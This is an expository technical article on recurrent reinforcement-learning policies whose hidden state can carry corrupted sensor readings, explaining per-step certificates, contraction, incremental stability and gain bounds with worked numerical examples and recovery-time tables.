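# Contracting recurrent policies: networks that provably forget corrupted observations

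## Recurrent policies and corrupted observations

A policy is the rule an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, uses to turn its observations into actions. A recurrent policy also carries a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, from one step to the next as its only record of past observations. Reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and reward, uses recurrent policies when the sensors deliver only part of the relevant information. But sensors fail and attackers tamper with them, and a corrupted reading that enters the hidden state can alter actions long after the sensor has recovered. Contracting networks are recurrent networks in which the effect of a corrupted reading provably dies out at a known rate.

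### Partial observability and the hidden state

The standard model of an agent with incomplete sensors is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) defines it by sets of states, actions and observations, a reward for each step, and two rules. The first gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the second gives the probability of each observation given the action and the resulting state. The agent has only the history of its observations and actions, not the state itself, so a policy is in general a function from histories to actions.

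Histories grow without end, and a practical agent needs a summary of fixed size. One exact summary is the belief, a probability distribution over the states, which Bayes' rule updates from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation. That update requires a model of the environment. A recurrent policy learns its own summary instead, with two functions that are usually neural networks:

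$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t), \qquad a_t = g(h_{t+1}).$$

The function $f$ updates the hidden state $h_t$ with the observation $o_t$, and $g$ computes the action $a_t$ from the result. In *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate*, Luo, Tu and colleagues describe a common design in which the network also receives the previous action and reward, and $o_t$ can stand for all three inputs. Whatever happened before step $t$ can influence $a_t$ only through $h_t$.

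The T-maze shows why some problems require such a record. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue indicates whether the reward lies to the left or right of a junction at the far end. The cue disappears after the first cell. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits the task to work by Bakker in 2001. In the version in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cue is the pair (1,0) for left or (0,1) for right, and the pair is (0,0) from the second step on. That version also strings many corridors together with a new cue in each, so the agent has to remember each new cue and discard the old one.

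*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) defines a policy's memory length as the smallest number of recent observations and actions that determines its choice of action. In the paper's passive T-maze, an episode lasts $T$ steps and the agent sees the goal at the first step. The optimal policy has memory length $T$ because the last turn depends on the first observation. It gets an expected return of 1.0, while the best policy that uses only the current observation has to guess at the junction and gets an expected return of 0.5.

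With $R$ possible cues, the agent needs to remember only $\log_2 R$ bits, or one bit for a choice between left and right. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), every trained network that solved the task carried at least that much through the corridor and nothing after the junction. Learning to hold even one bit for a long time is hard. Using small networks, Ni and colleagues found in 2023 that agents built on the LSTM, a widely used recurrent network with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory, began to falter at a memory length of 250 and fell below the guessing policy. Agents built on transformers, which look back over a window of stored observations, solved the task at memory lengths up to 1,500.

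### Pulses and sustained perturbations

Suppose the policy receives $\tilde o_t = o_t + \delta_t$ in place of the true observation $o_t$. The observation perturbation $\delta_t$ has size at most $\varepsilon$ when $\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is a norm, a measure of a vector's length. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest entry in absolute value. The choice of norm matters when observations have many entries. For example, a perturbation of 0.15 in the maximum norm on a 111-entry observation can have a Euclidean norm of about 1.58.

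The perturbation changes what the agent observes but not the environment itself. For example, noise in a car's satellite positioning changes the reported position but not where the car is. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) formalized this setting as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, in which an adversary alters the observed state while the environment transitions from the true state.

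A pulse corrupts the observation at a single step, with $\delta_t = 0$ at all others, while a sustained perturbation corrupts it at every step. After a pulse, the observations are clean again, so any remaining error must be in the hidden state or in changes the agent's actions have made to the environment. Under a sustained perturbation, new error arrives while old error is still present, and the concern is how much error accumulates.

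Some work limits the total perturbation over an episode instead of its size at each step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) requires $\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|^2} \le B$, and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) uses a budget of the same form. With $B = 1$ and 100 steps, an adversary can use the whole budget on one perturbation of size 1 or apply a perturbation of size 0.1 at every step. The proof by Kumar and colleagues reduces the worst case to an adversary that uses the whole budget at the first step.

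An adversary can also target a policy's memory. Kraske and colleagues contrast errors that depend only on the state and action with errors that may depend on the entire history, and so exploit the policy's own dependence on history. They study finite-state controllers, whose memory is one of finitely many nodes, updated with each observation. They prove that, against such a controller, an error that depends only on the state, the action and the current node can do as much harm as any that depends on the full history.

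Memory can also help protect against corruption, because past readings help expose a false one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small grid world in which an adversary could repeatedly drive a memoryless agent into traps. A controller with eight memory nodes almost eliminated the adversary's effect. Ordinary training did not produce this benefit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the paper's standard LSTM policy earned 5,609 without attack and −886 under the strongest attack, while a standard policy without memory earned 7,117 and −660. Training against a learned adversary raised the LSTM's score under attack to 2,485, and adding a penalty on abrupt changes in the policy's output raised it to 4,806. Because both standard policies collapsed, these scores don't show how much of the LSTM's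 loss under attack came through its hidden state.

### Certificates for a single step

Training against known attacks leaves open whether a new attack would succeed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size can. The per-step version covers one action at a time. For a policy $\pi$ that acts on the current state $s$, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, define it as the largest size $\bar\varepsilon$ such that

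$$\pi(s + \delta) = \pi(s) \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_2 \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

They compute a lower bound on this size, the certified radius $r_t$, by a technique called randomized smoothing. The starting point is a network that estimates the future reward of each action. They add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input many times, average the estimates, and rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1. If the best action scores $q_1$ and the runner-up $q_2$, then

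$$r_t = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 1$, $q_1 = 0.7$ and $q_2 = 0.5$ the radius is about 0.26. A wider gap between the two actions gives a larger radius.

For a policy without memory, such radii combine into a guarantee for the whole episode. If the first perturbation lies within the first radius, the agent takes the action it would have taken anyway. The environment then responds as it would have, so the next true observation is the same, and the argument repeats. Kumar and colleagues point out that if the perturbation at even one step exceeds its radius, no useful bound on the total reward remains.

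Per-step certificates do not combine into a guarantee over the whole trajectory for a recurrent policy, even when every perturbation stays within its certified bound. The policy's action depends on the pair $(h_t, o_t)$, but a per-step certificate varies $o_t$ while holding $h_t$ fixed. A perturbation too small to change the action at its own step can still change the hidden state. At the next step, the environment and the true observation are the same as in the clean run, but the hidden state is different, and the certificate assumes it is clean. Many published bounds avoid this problem because they assume a policy with no memory. For example, *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) derives its bounds for a policy that acts on the current perturbed state alone.

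A small constructed example shows the failure. The cue reading $c_t$ is +1 for left or −1 for right at the first step and 0 afterwards, and the hidden state adds up the readings: $h_{t+1} = h_t + c_t$ with $h_0 = 0$. The policy moves forward in the corridor, and at the junction it turns left if $h_{t+1}$ is positive and right if it is negative. Suppose the correct turn is left and a sustained perturbation subtracts 0.3 from every cue reading.

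| Step | True reading | Received reading | Clean $h_{t+1}$ | Corrupted $h_{t+1}$ | Clean action | Per-step radius | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cue) | +1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | forward | unlimited | forward |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | forward | unlimited | forward |
| 2 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | forward | unlimited | forward |
| 3 | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.2 | forward | unlimited | forward |
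| 4 (junction) | 0 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | left | 1 | **right** |

In the corridor no cue reading can change the action, so the radius there is infinite. At the junction the clean hidden state is 1, and only a perturbation of size 1 or more could stop the left turn. Yet the agent turns the wrong way even though every perturbation has size 0.3.

Recomputing the radius during the corrupted run does not help. Suppose the sensor recovers just before the junction and reads the true value of 0. The hidden state is already −0.2, so the policy turns right, and a certifier that starts from that hidden state correctly proves that perturbations smaller than 0.2 will not change this wrong turn. A single pulse of −1.2 anywhere in the corridor has the same effect, and a longer corridor would not remove the error because the update never discards anything. With $h_{t+1} = 0.5\,h_t + c_t$, the accumulated error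 would stay below 0.6, but the halving would also shrink the cue.

Trained networks are less fragile than this one, but their errors can linger too. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports tests on policies trained to play maze tasks and video games from the Procgen suite. The tests added noise to a policy's hidden state at one step without altering the observations. Hidden states that had settled into a repeating cycle could return to a stable cycle after the noise, but in the games Bossfight and Bigfish some made prolonged excursions first. Because such tests cover only the runs that were tried, they don't bound how long an excursion can last.

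Some methods certify whole sequences without placing special requirements on the network. The smoothing method of Kumar and colleagues covers partially observable tasks and gives a lower bound on total reward that holds even if some actions change, but it does not bound how long the policy takes to return to normal behaviour. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, certify recurrent classifiers when every input in a sequence may change by up to $\varepsilon$. Their verifier computes an interval for each neuron at each step and, where the interval straddles zero, bounds the neuron's nonlinear response between two straight lines. The error from this approximation accumulates through the recurrence, so the verifier fails to certify many robust inputs. Splitting the worst intervals at zero allows it to certify some of them, but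 the running time grows with sequence length. Each proof also covers only the neighbourhood of one known input sequence, whereas a deployed policy encounters sequences not known in advance.

### How much one step can amplify an error

A guarantee for all sequences has to come from the update $f$ itself, and the natural tool is the Lipschitz constant. For a function $F$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that $\|F(x) - F(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ for all $x$ and $y$. It caps how far the function can spread two inputs apart. Liu, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Analysis of Classification Using Recurrent Neural Networks with Perturbed Sequential Input*, use one such constant for the input and another for the hidden state. Written for a policy, with $\tilde h_t$ as the corrupted hidden state, their argument gives

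$$\|\tilde h_{t+1} - h_{t+1}\| \;\le\; L_h\,\|\tilde h_t - h_t\| + L_o\,\|\delta_t\|.$$

The constant $L_o$ bounds the effect of a changed observation when both copies start from the same hidden state. A per-step certificate covers only this effect. The term with $L_h$ accounts for the error already in memory. In the corridor example both constants equal 1, so the errors add.

When the update is linear in the hidden state, $h_{t+1} = A h_t + B o_t$, the constant $L_h$ in the Euclidean norm is the spectral norm of the matrix $A$, the largest factor by which $A$ can stretch a vector in one step. The spectral radius is a different quantity: the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of $A$, which sets the long-run rate of growth or decay when the same matrix acts over and over. The two can disagree sharply, as they do for

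$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the spectral radius is 0.5 and every error eventually vanishes. But the spectral norm is about 2.12, so a single step can more than double an error's length. An error of $(0, 1)$ becomes $(2, 0.5)$ after one step, with length 2.06. Its length is 2.02 after two steps, 1.5 after three and 1.0 after four. It first falls below its starting length at the fifth step, when it is 0.63, and it is 0.04 after ten. A corrupted reading could therefore do more harm one or two steps later than when it arrived.

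A spectral radius below 1 is enough here because the matrix never changes. In a nonlinear recurrent network, the matrix that carries small errors forward changes with the hidden state and observation. If the network alternates between $A$ and its transpose $A^\top$, both matrices have a spectral radius of 0.5, but the product $A^\top A$ has an eigenvalue of about 4.49. An error in the matching direction therefore grows by that factor every two steps, or about 1,800-fold in ten. Checking the eigenvalues one step at a time would miss this growth. A spectral norm below 1 at every step rules it out, because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. That test is stricter than necessary, since a network that always uses $A$ fails it even though every error in that network dies out.

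A useful guarantee must allow this kind of temporary growth and still hold for every sequence of observations. Contraction is one such guarantee. It means that any two hidden states fed the same observations approach each other at a geometric rate. A recurrent network with this property loses the error whatever it observes next, so the question is which networks have it.

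## Contraction, incremental stability and finite gain

Run two copies of a recurrent network $h_{t+1} = f(h_t, o_t)$ from hidden states $a$ and $b$, and feed both the same observations. The network is contracting if there are constants $K \ge 1$ and $0 \le \lambda < 1$ such that

$$\|h_t^a - h_t^b\| \;\le\; K\lambda^t\,\|a - b\|$$

for every pair of starting states, every observation sequence and every step $t$. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, use this form of the definition, with $\alpha$ in place of $\lambda$. The contraction rate $\lambda$ sets how fast the distance must shrink in the long run, and the overshoot constant $K$ allows it to grow for a while first. The network $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + o_t$ contracts with $K = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, because the same $o_t$ enters both copies and cancels in their difference.

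The same two constants must hold for every observation sequence. Consider $h_{t+1} = \frac{|o_t|}{1+|o_t|}h_t$. The distance between two hidden states is multiplied by 0.5 per step when the observation is 1, by 0.9 when it is 9 and by 0.99 when it is 99. Each constant sequence has a rate below 1, but no single rate below 1 works for all of them, so the network is contracting only if its observations are restricted to a bounded set.

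### Forgetting the past

Engineers often describe contracting networks as converging whatever their past. For a corrupted sensor, this has a precise meaning. Suppose the corruption ends at step $s$ and leaves the hidden state at $\tilde h_s$ instead of $h_s$. The different pasts matter only through these two vectors, so the definition applies with them as starting states:

$$\|\tilde h_{s+t} - h_{s+t}\| \le K\lambda^t\,\|\tilde h_s - h_s\|.$$

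The bound holds only if both copies receive the same observations after step $s$. Otherwise they need not approach each other. For example, the halving network above settles at 2 if it keeps receiving 1 and at 0 if it keeps receiving 0, whatever its initial state. If a corrupted action has moved a robot to a different place, its later observations will differ from those of the clean run, and contraction of the network alone gives no bound in that case.

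Some older properties related to contraction require convergence but no particular rate. Jaeger introduced the echo state property in 2001 for networks with fixed random recurrent weights and a trained output layer. A network has this property if the whole past input sequence determines its present hidden state, regardless of where it started long ago. The usual definition assumes bounded inputs. Asymptotic incremental stability, as defined in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-time Nonlinear Systems* (Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, 2016), likewise requires only that the distance between two runs stay below some function of the starting distance and elapsed time, where the function decays to zero as time passes.

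A network can meet both of these conditions without contracting. In

$$h_{t+1} = \frac{h_t}{1+|h_t|} + o_t,$$

two hidden states at distance $d$ are at most $d/(1+d/2)$ apart after one step, and at most $d/(1+td/2)$ apart after $t$ steps, for any shared observations. The distance therefore always tends to zero. But if the observations are all 0 and the copies start at 1 and 0, the distance is exactly $1/(1+t)$: about 0.09 after ten steps and 0.01 after a hundred. Any bound of the form $K\lambda^t$ eventually drops below that.

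A bounded hidden state does not guarantee that runs of a network converge. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, point out that sigmoid activations keep the hidden state within fixed limits, but nearby states can still separate rapidly and chaotically. Even if every run ends at the same point, there may be no fixed limit on how long two runs stay apart. For example, suppose a network's hidden state moves one unit toward zero at each step and stops there. Copies that start at 1,000 and 1,001 both reach zero, but they stay one unit apart for the first 1,000 steps, and copies that start further out stay apart for longer. Rüffer, van de Wouw and Mueller (2013), in *Convergent systems vs. incremental stability*, give a continuous-time version of this example and prove that the problem disappears when the state stays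 in a bounded, closed region.

Contraction does not guarantee that the hidden state stays bounded. If the halving network receives the observation $t$ at step $t$, every run approaches $2t - 4$, which grows without bound, even though the runs converge to one another.

### Measuring distance with a metric

Bounding $K$ and $\lambda$ from the definition would mean comparing infinitely many pairs of runs. A metric, a weighted way of measuring distance between hidden states, reduces the work to one step. The network $h_{t+1} = Ah_t + o_t$ with

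$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^t = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9^t & 10t\cdot 0.9^{t-1} \\ 0 & 0.9^t \end{pmatrix}$$

shows why it helps. The spectral radius is 0.9 and, as in the earlier matrix example, errors can grow before they die out. An error of $(0,1)$ grows to about 38.7 times its length by the ninth step, and it does not fall below its starting length until step 63. The norm of $A^t$ is about $11.1\,t$ times $0.9^t$, so no $K$ works with $\lambda = 0.9$ itself. With $\lambda = 0.95$ the smallest valid $K$ is about 76, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ it is about 43. A network thus has many valid pairs of constants, and a slower guaranteed rate comes with a smaller overshoot.

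In the Euclidean norm one step can multiply an error's length by about 10. Now count the second coordinate 100 times as heavily, which means measuring $\|\Theta h\|$ with $\Theta = \mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$. The error $(0,1)$ then starts with length 100 and becomes $(10, 0.9)$, whose weighted length is 90.6. In these units the largest one-step factor is the spectral norm of

$$\Theta A\Theta^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

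which is about 0.951. Every error shrinks at every step, and the temporary growth was an effect of the old ruler. Converting back to ordinary length costs a factor of up to 100, so this metric proves contraction with $K = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.951$. The smallest $K$ that works at that rate is about 74.

For a nonlinear network, the matrix that carries tiny errors forward is the Jacobian $J(h,o)$, the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ with respect to the hidden state. The infinitesimal form of the test is

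$$\|\Theta\,J(h,o)\,\Theta^{-1}\| \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and } o.$$

This condition on tiny errors also controls large ones. If we apply one update, with the same observation, to every point on the straight line between two hidden states, the line becomes a curve. Each short piece shrinks by at least the factor $\lambda$ in weighted length, so the curve is at most $\lambda$ times as long as the line. The weighted distance between the two states therefore falls to at most $\lambda$ times its original value after one step, and $\lambda^t$ times after $t$ steps. If $m\|v\| \le \|\Theta v\| \le M\|v\|$ for every vector $v$, the overshoot constant is at most $M/m$.

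Lohmiller and Slotine built their 1998 theory on this infinitesimal view, and Davydov and Bullo (2024) credit them with the term "contraction analysis". Tran and colleagues trace the wider idea of solutions converging to one another back to Trefftz's and Reissig's studies of forced oscillators. According to Davydov and Bullo, a test on the Jacobian is equivalent to a test on the system's equations in any norm. For a network with a fixed metric, the second test directly checks that $\|\Theta(f(a,o)-f(b,o))\| \le \lambda\|\Theta(a-b)\|$ for all pairs of states $a$ and $b$. It also works for activations with corners, where the Jacobian does not exist.

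Lohmiller and Slotine let the weighting $\Theta$ vary with the state and with time, but Tran and colleagues also require it to stay between fixed positive limits. Without the lower limit, an unstable system can appear to contract. Under $h_{t+1} = 2h_t$ every error doubles, yet if the unit of measurement grows fourfold at each step, the measured error halves. The upper limit ensures that the bound does not depend on the starting time. With both limits and a differentiable update, Tran and colleagues show that contraction is equivalent to incremental stability with a geometric rate. Every network with this kind of stability therefore has a suitable metric, though perhaps not a constant one. Rüffer and colleagues note that incremental stability in Angeli's sense also depends on the coordinates, because coordinates that stretch distances without limit can destroy a bound.

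### When the observations differ

While a sensor is still faulty, the two copies receive different observations. Incremental input-to-state stability (δISS), which Angeli introduced in 2002, covers this case. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, define it for discrete time by the inequality

$$\|h_t - \tilde h_t\| \;\le\; \beta(\|h_0 - \tilde h_0\|, t) + \sigma\!\left(\sup_k \|o_k - \tilde o_k\|\right),$$

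which must hold for all starting states and all pairs of observation sequences. The function $\beta$ is zero when the starting states agree, increases with their distance and decays to zero with time. The function $\sigma$ is zero at zero and increases without limit. For the halving network, $\beta = 0.5^t\,|h_0 - \tilde h_0|$ and $\sigma$ is twice the largest difference between observations.

Taken literally, the second term never decays after a pulse, because the largest difference stays the largest. Applying the bound again from the end of the pulse fixes this, since the observations then agree and only the decaying term remains. Allan, Rawlings and Teel (2020) formalize this in *Nonlinear Detectability and Incremental Input/output-to-state Stability*. For a broader property that also takes outputs into account, they prove that a bound by the largest difference is equivalent to one that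 discounts each difference by its age. Older observations therefore matter less, which is called fading memory.

Without the word "incremental" the guarantee is much weaker. Ordinary input-to-state stability (ISS) compares one run with zero instead of with another run, and requires $\|h_t\| \le \beta(\|h_0\|, t) + \sigma(\sup_k\|o_k\|)$. Consider

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{2|o_t|}{1+|o_t|}\,h_t\right).$$

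If no observation exceeds 1 in size, the factor in front of $h_t$ is at most 1 and the hidden state decays to zero. If some observation exceeds 1 in size, the hidden state is still smaller than 1 from the first step on. The network is therefore ISS, with $\sigma(s) = s$. Under a constant observation of 9, however, the factor is 1.8, and runs that start above zero settle near +0.933 while runs that start below zero settle near −0.933. The network is not δISS, because two runs with identical observations can end up about 1.87 apart.

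One corrupted reading can do permanent damage here. Suppose the hidden state has settled at +0.933 and the sensor delivers 0 once instead of 9. The next hidden state is $\tanh(0) = 0$, and it remains 0 however many correct readings of 9 follow. Networks designed to store a bit rely on such a pair of stable states. Bayer, Bürger and Allgöwer state in *Discrete-time Incremental ISS* that every δISS system is ISS, but some ISS systems are not δISS. Linear systems do not have this gap. As Manchester and colleagues explain, the difference between two runs of a linear network on the same inputs obeys the network's own equation without inputs, so stability around zero and stability between runs are the same thing.

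Contraction does not imply δISS either. The network $h_{t+1} = 0.5h_t + o_t^2$ contracts with $K = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, since the squared observation cancels when two copies receive the same input. If one copy receives 10 at every step and the other receives 10.1, the squares differ by 2.01 and the hidden states settle 4.02 apart. With 1,000 and 1,000.1, the observations still differ by 0.1, but the hidden states settle about 400 apart. This gap grows without limit as the observations grow, so no function of their difference alone can bound it.

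### The incremental gain

Control engineers often want one number for sensitivity. The incremental gain $\gamma$ is the smallest number such that two runs from the same starting state satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|y_t - \tilde y_t\|^2} \;\le\; \gamma\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=0}^{T}\|o_t - \tilde o_t\|^2}$$

for all observation sequences and every length $T$, where $y_t$ is the network's output. Revay and colleagues treat it as a Lipschitz bound on the map from whole input sequences to whole output sequences. The right-hand side matches the budget $B$ that Kumar and colleagues place on an adversary, so the total change in output over an episode is at most $\gamma B$.

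The halving network, with its updated hidden state as output, has a gain of 2, because a constant difference of 1 between observations builds up to a difference of 2 in the hidden state. The matrix network has a gain of about 1,000, although its errors decay at a rate of almost 0.9 per step. A constant difference of 1 in the second observation entry builds up to 10 in the second coordinate. The matrix multiplies this by 10, and the slow decay of the first coordinate multiplies it by 10 again, which gives 1,000. For comparison, $h_{t+1} = 0.9h_t + o_t$ has a gain of 10.

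The summing network $h_{t+1} = h_t + o_t$ from the corridor example never discards an error, so it has no finite gain. If two observation sequences differ by a constant amount at every step, the ratio in the definition is about 58 after a hundred steps and keeps growing.

| Update | Contracting | δISS | Incremental gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5h + o$ | yes | yes | 2 |
| $Ah + o$, spectral radius 0.9 | yes, with large $K$ | yes | about 1,000 |
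| $0.5h + o^2$ | yes | only for bounded $o$ | finite only for bounded $o$ |
| $h/(1+\lvert h\rvert) + o$ | no | yes | none |
| $\tanh\left(\frac{2\lvert o\rvert}{1+\lvert o\rvert}h\right)$ | no | no | none |
| $h + o$ | no | no | none |

The fourth row shows that δISS does not guarantee a finite gain. That network's hidden state settles near +0.105 if it receives +0.01 at every step, and near −0.105 if it receives −0.01. An observation difference of 0.02 therefore produces a hidden-state difference of 0.21, about ten times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the observation difference shrinks toward zero, because the network hardly corrects small errors near zero. The function $\sigma$ in the δISS bound still exists, but it rises like a square root near zero, so no straight line through the origin lies above it.

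A finite gain does not guarantee contraction either. Suppose the halving network also has a second cell that sums all observations, and the output depends only on the first cell. The gain is still 2, but an error in the second cell never decays. After a pulse, a finite gain does guarantee that the squared output errors have a finite sum, so the output error must die out, but the gain alone does not bound how long this takes.

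### From contraction to a finite gain

Contraction yields a finite gain under one extra condition: the network must react to changes in the observation with a fixed Lipschitz constant $L_o$, whatever the hidden state. The proof changes the observations one step at a time. Start with the clean run, then corrupt only the first observation, then the first two, and so on. Neighbouring runs in this chain differ in a single observation, say at step $i$. That difference moves the hidden state by at most $L_o\|\delta_i\|$, and from then on both runs receive the same observations, so contraction applies. Adding up the chain for runs that share a starting state gives

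$$\|\tilde h_{t+1} - h_{t+1}\| \;\le\; K L_o \sum_{i=0}^{t} \lambda^{t-i}\,\|\delta_i\|,$$

and the gain from observations to hidden states is at most $KL_o/(1-\lambda)$. If the output is a Lipschitz function of the hidden state, its constant multiplies the result. The bound is exact for the halving network, where it gives $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. For the matrix network, with the constants that the metric proves, it gives about 2,060 against a true gain of about 1,000. The same inequality also implies δISS, because the sum is at most $1/(1-\lambda)$ times the largest perturbation.

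The network with the squared observation fails the extra condition because the slope of $o^2$ grows with $o$. If $|o_t| \le M$ for all $t$, the slope is at most $2M$ and the gain at most $4M$. Such bounds on the inputs are common in the theory. Bayer and colleagues keep the inputs in a closed, bounded set and show that an update whose Lipschitz constant in the state is below 1 is then δISS. Allan and colleagues report that Angeli also needed such a set to prove that every δISS system has a matching Lyapunov function, a generalized distance between two runs that certifies δISS.

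Many recurrent networks satisfy the condition by construction because their activations have bounded slope. In a recurrent equilibrium network, for instance, everything except the activations is linear, so a contracting network of this type has a finite gain. D'Amico and colleagues study networks of the form $h_{t+1} = \phi(Ah_t + Bo_t)$, where $\phi$ applies Lipschitz functions entry by entry. Their class includes echo state networks. They measure the distance between two runs by a weighted square $V$, and under a matrix condition on $A$ they prove that

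$$V_{t+1} - V_t \;\le\; -c\,\|h_t - \tilde h_t\|^2 + d\,\|o_t - \tilde o_t\|^2$$

for positive constants $c$ and $d$. They use this inequality to establish δISS, but it gives a gain as well. Adding it up over time makes the left side collapse to the final $V$ minus the first, which is zero for runs with the same start. The final $V$ cannot be negative, so the sum of squared state differences is at most $d/c$ times the sum of squared observation differences, and the gain is at most $\sqrt{d/c}$. For $h_{t+1} = \tanh(0.5h_t + o_t)$ the best constants give 2, the same as for the linear halving network.

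Metrics can give these results directly if they account for small changes in the input as well as in the state. In continuous time, *Backstepping design for incremental stability* (2010) shows that a system is δISS if displacements shrink in the metric, up to a term proportional to the input change, and the state space is complete under that metric. In discrete time, *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) shows that a quadratic inequality for infinitesimal differences carries over to finite ones.

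### Guarantees and measurements

One can also estimate contraction and gain from data by running pairs of copies on recorded observations and taking the largest ratios. Such an estimate is a lower bound, since pairs outside the sample may have larger ratios. Suppose every recorded observation for the tanh network above lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The factor in front of $h_t$ is then at most 0.67, so every measured distance shrinks by at least a third per step and the network appears to be contracting with $K = 1$. But a run of corrupted readings near 9 gives it two stable states. Similarly, data on the squared network with $|o_t| \le 1$ would never give a gain estimate above 4, but readings near 1,000 bring the ratio to about 4,000.

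A clean data set contains no corrupted observations. Manchester and colleagues argue more generally that a learned model's stability must hold for arbitrary inputs, because training data are always incomplete and the model is meant to be used on inputs that nobody has seen yet.

A guarantee over a stated range of observations lies between the two. It is proven, but it holds only while the observations stay in that range. If the proof also assumes that the hidden state stays in some region, the designer must show that it does. A designer can enforce the observation range by clipping observations before they enter the network. Clipping to the interval from −1 to 1 never increases the difference between two readings, so the squared network with clipped observations has a gain of at most 4 on every sequence.

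Proofs over all inputs can be loose. Even for a feedforward network, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Revay and colleagues note, so practical methods compute upper bounds instead. A failed test with one metric does not show that a network fails to contract, because another metric might succeed. Measurements limit how loose a proved upper bound can be, because every measured ratio is a lower bound on the true gain. For the matrix network, a long run with a constant unit difference in the second observation entry gives a ratio close to 1,000. The proved bound is 2,060, so a better metric could lower it by at most about half.

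## How long a perturbation stays in the hidden state

Let $d_t$ be the distance between the clean and the corrupted hidden state, in the metric in which every update shrinks distances by at least the factor $\lambda$, and write $\varepsilon_t = \|\delta_t\|$. The one-step bound of Liu and colleagues holds for a contracting network with $\lambda$ in place of $L_h$. Adding and subtracting $f(\tilde h_t, o_t)$ shows why:

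$$\tilde h_{t+1} - h_{t+1} = \underbrace{f(\tilde h_t, o_t+\delta_t) - f(\tilde h_t, o_t)}_{\text{new corruption}} \;+\; \underbrace{f(\tilde h_t, o_t) - f(h_t, o_t)}_{\text{old error}}.$$

Contraction limits the old error to $\lambda d_t$, and the new corruption adds at most $L\varepsilon_t$, where $L$, the network's sensitivity to its input, is the earlier constant $L_o$ with hidden states measured in the metric. Therefore

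$$d_{t+1} \le \lambda\, d_t + L\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad d_t \le \lambda^t d_0 + L\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\lambda^{t-1-i}\,\varepsilon_i.$$

The network $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + L o_t$ attains the bound when all the perturbations have the same sign, so no tighter bound is possible from $\lambda$ and $L$ alone.

### Pulses, sustained perturbations and budgets

A pulse of size $\varepsilon$ puts an error of at most $L\varepsilon$ into the hidden state, and $n$ steps later at most $\lambda^n L\varepsilon$ remains. The error is below a tolerance $\tau$ once

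$$n \ge \frac{\ln(L\varepsilon/\tau)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, this takes 4 steps for $\lambda = 0.5$, 22 for $\lambda = 0.9$ and 230 for $\lambda = 0.99$. The size of the pulse matters much less than the rate. Doubling the pulse adds 1, 7 or 69 steps respectively.

Under a sustained perturbation the sum is a geometric series, and the error stays below $L\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$. This ceiling is 0.2, 1 and 10 for the same three rates, and the bound reaches nine tenths of it after the same 4, 22 and 230 steps. In an episode of 100 steps, a network with $\lambda = 0.99$ can accumulate an error of at most about 6.3. Recovery takes longer after a long attack than after a pulse because the error starts higher.

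| $\lambda$ | Steps for a pulse of 0.1 to fall to 0.01 | Ceiling under a sustained 0.1 | Steps from the ceiling to 0.01 | Largest error under a total budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 1 | 44 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 10 | 688 | 7.09 |

The last column covers an adversary limited by the total budget $B$ used in the smoothing work of Kumar and colleagues. If the two copies start in the same state, applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the sum gives $d_t \le LB/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$. To come close to this limit, the adversary has to make each perturbation $1/\lambda$ times as large as the one before, so the largest comes last.

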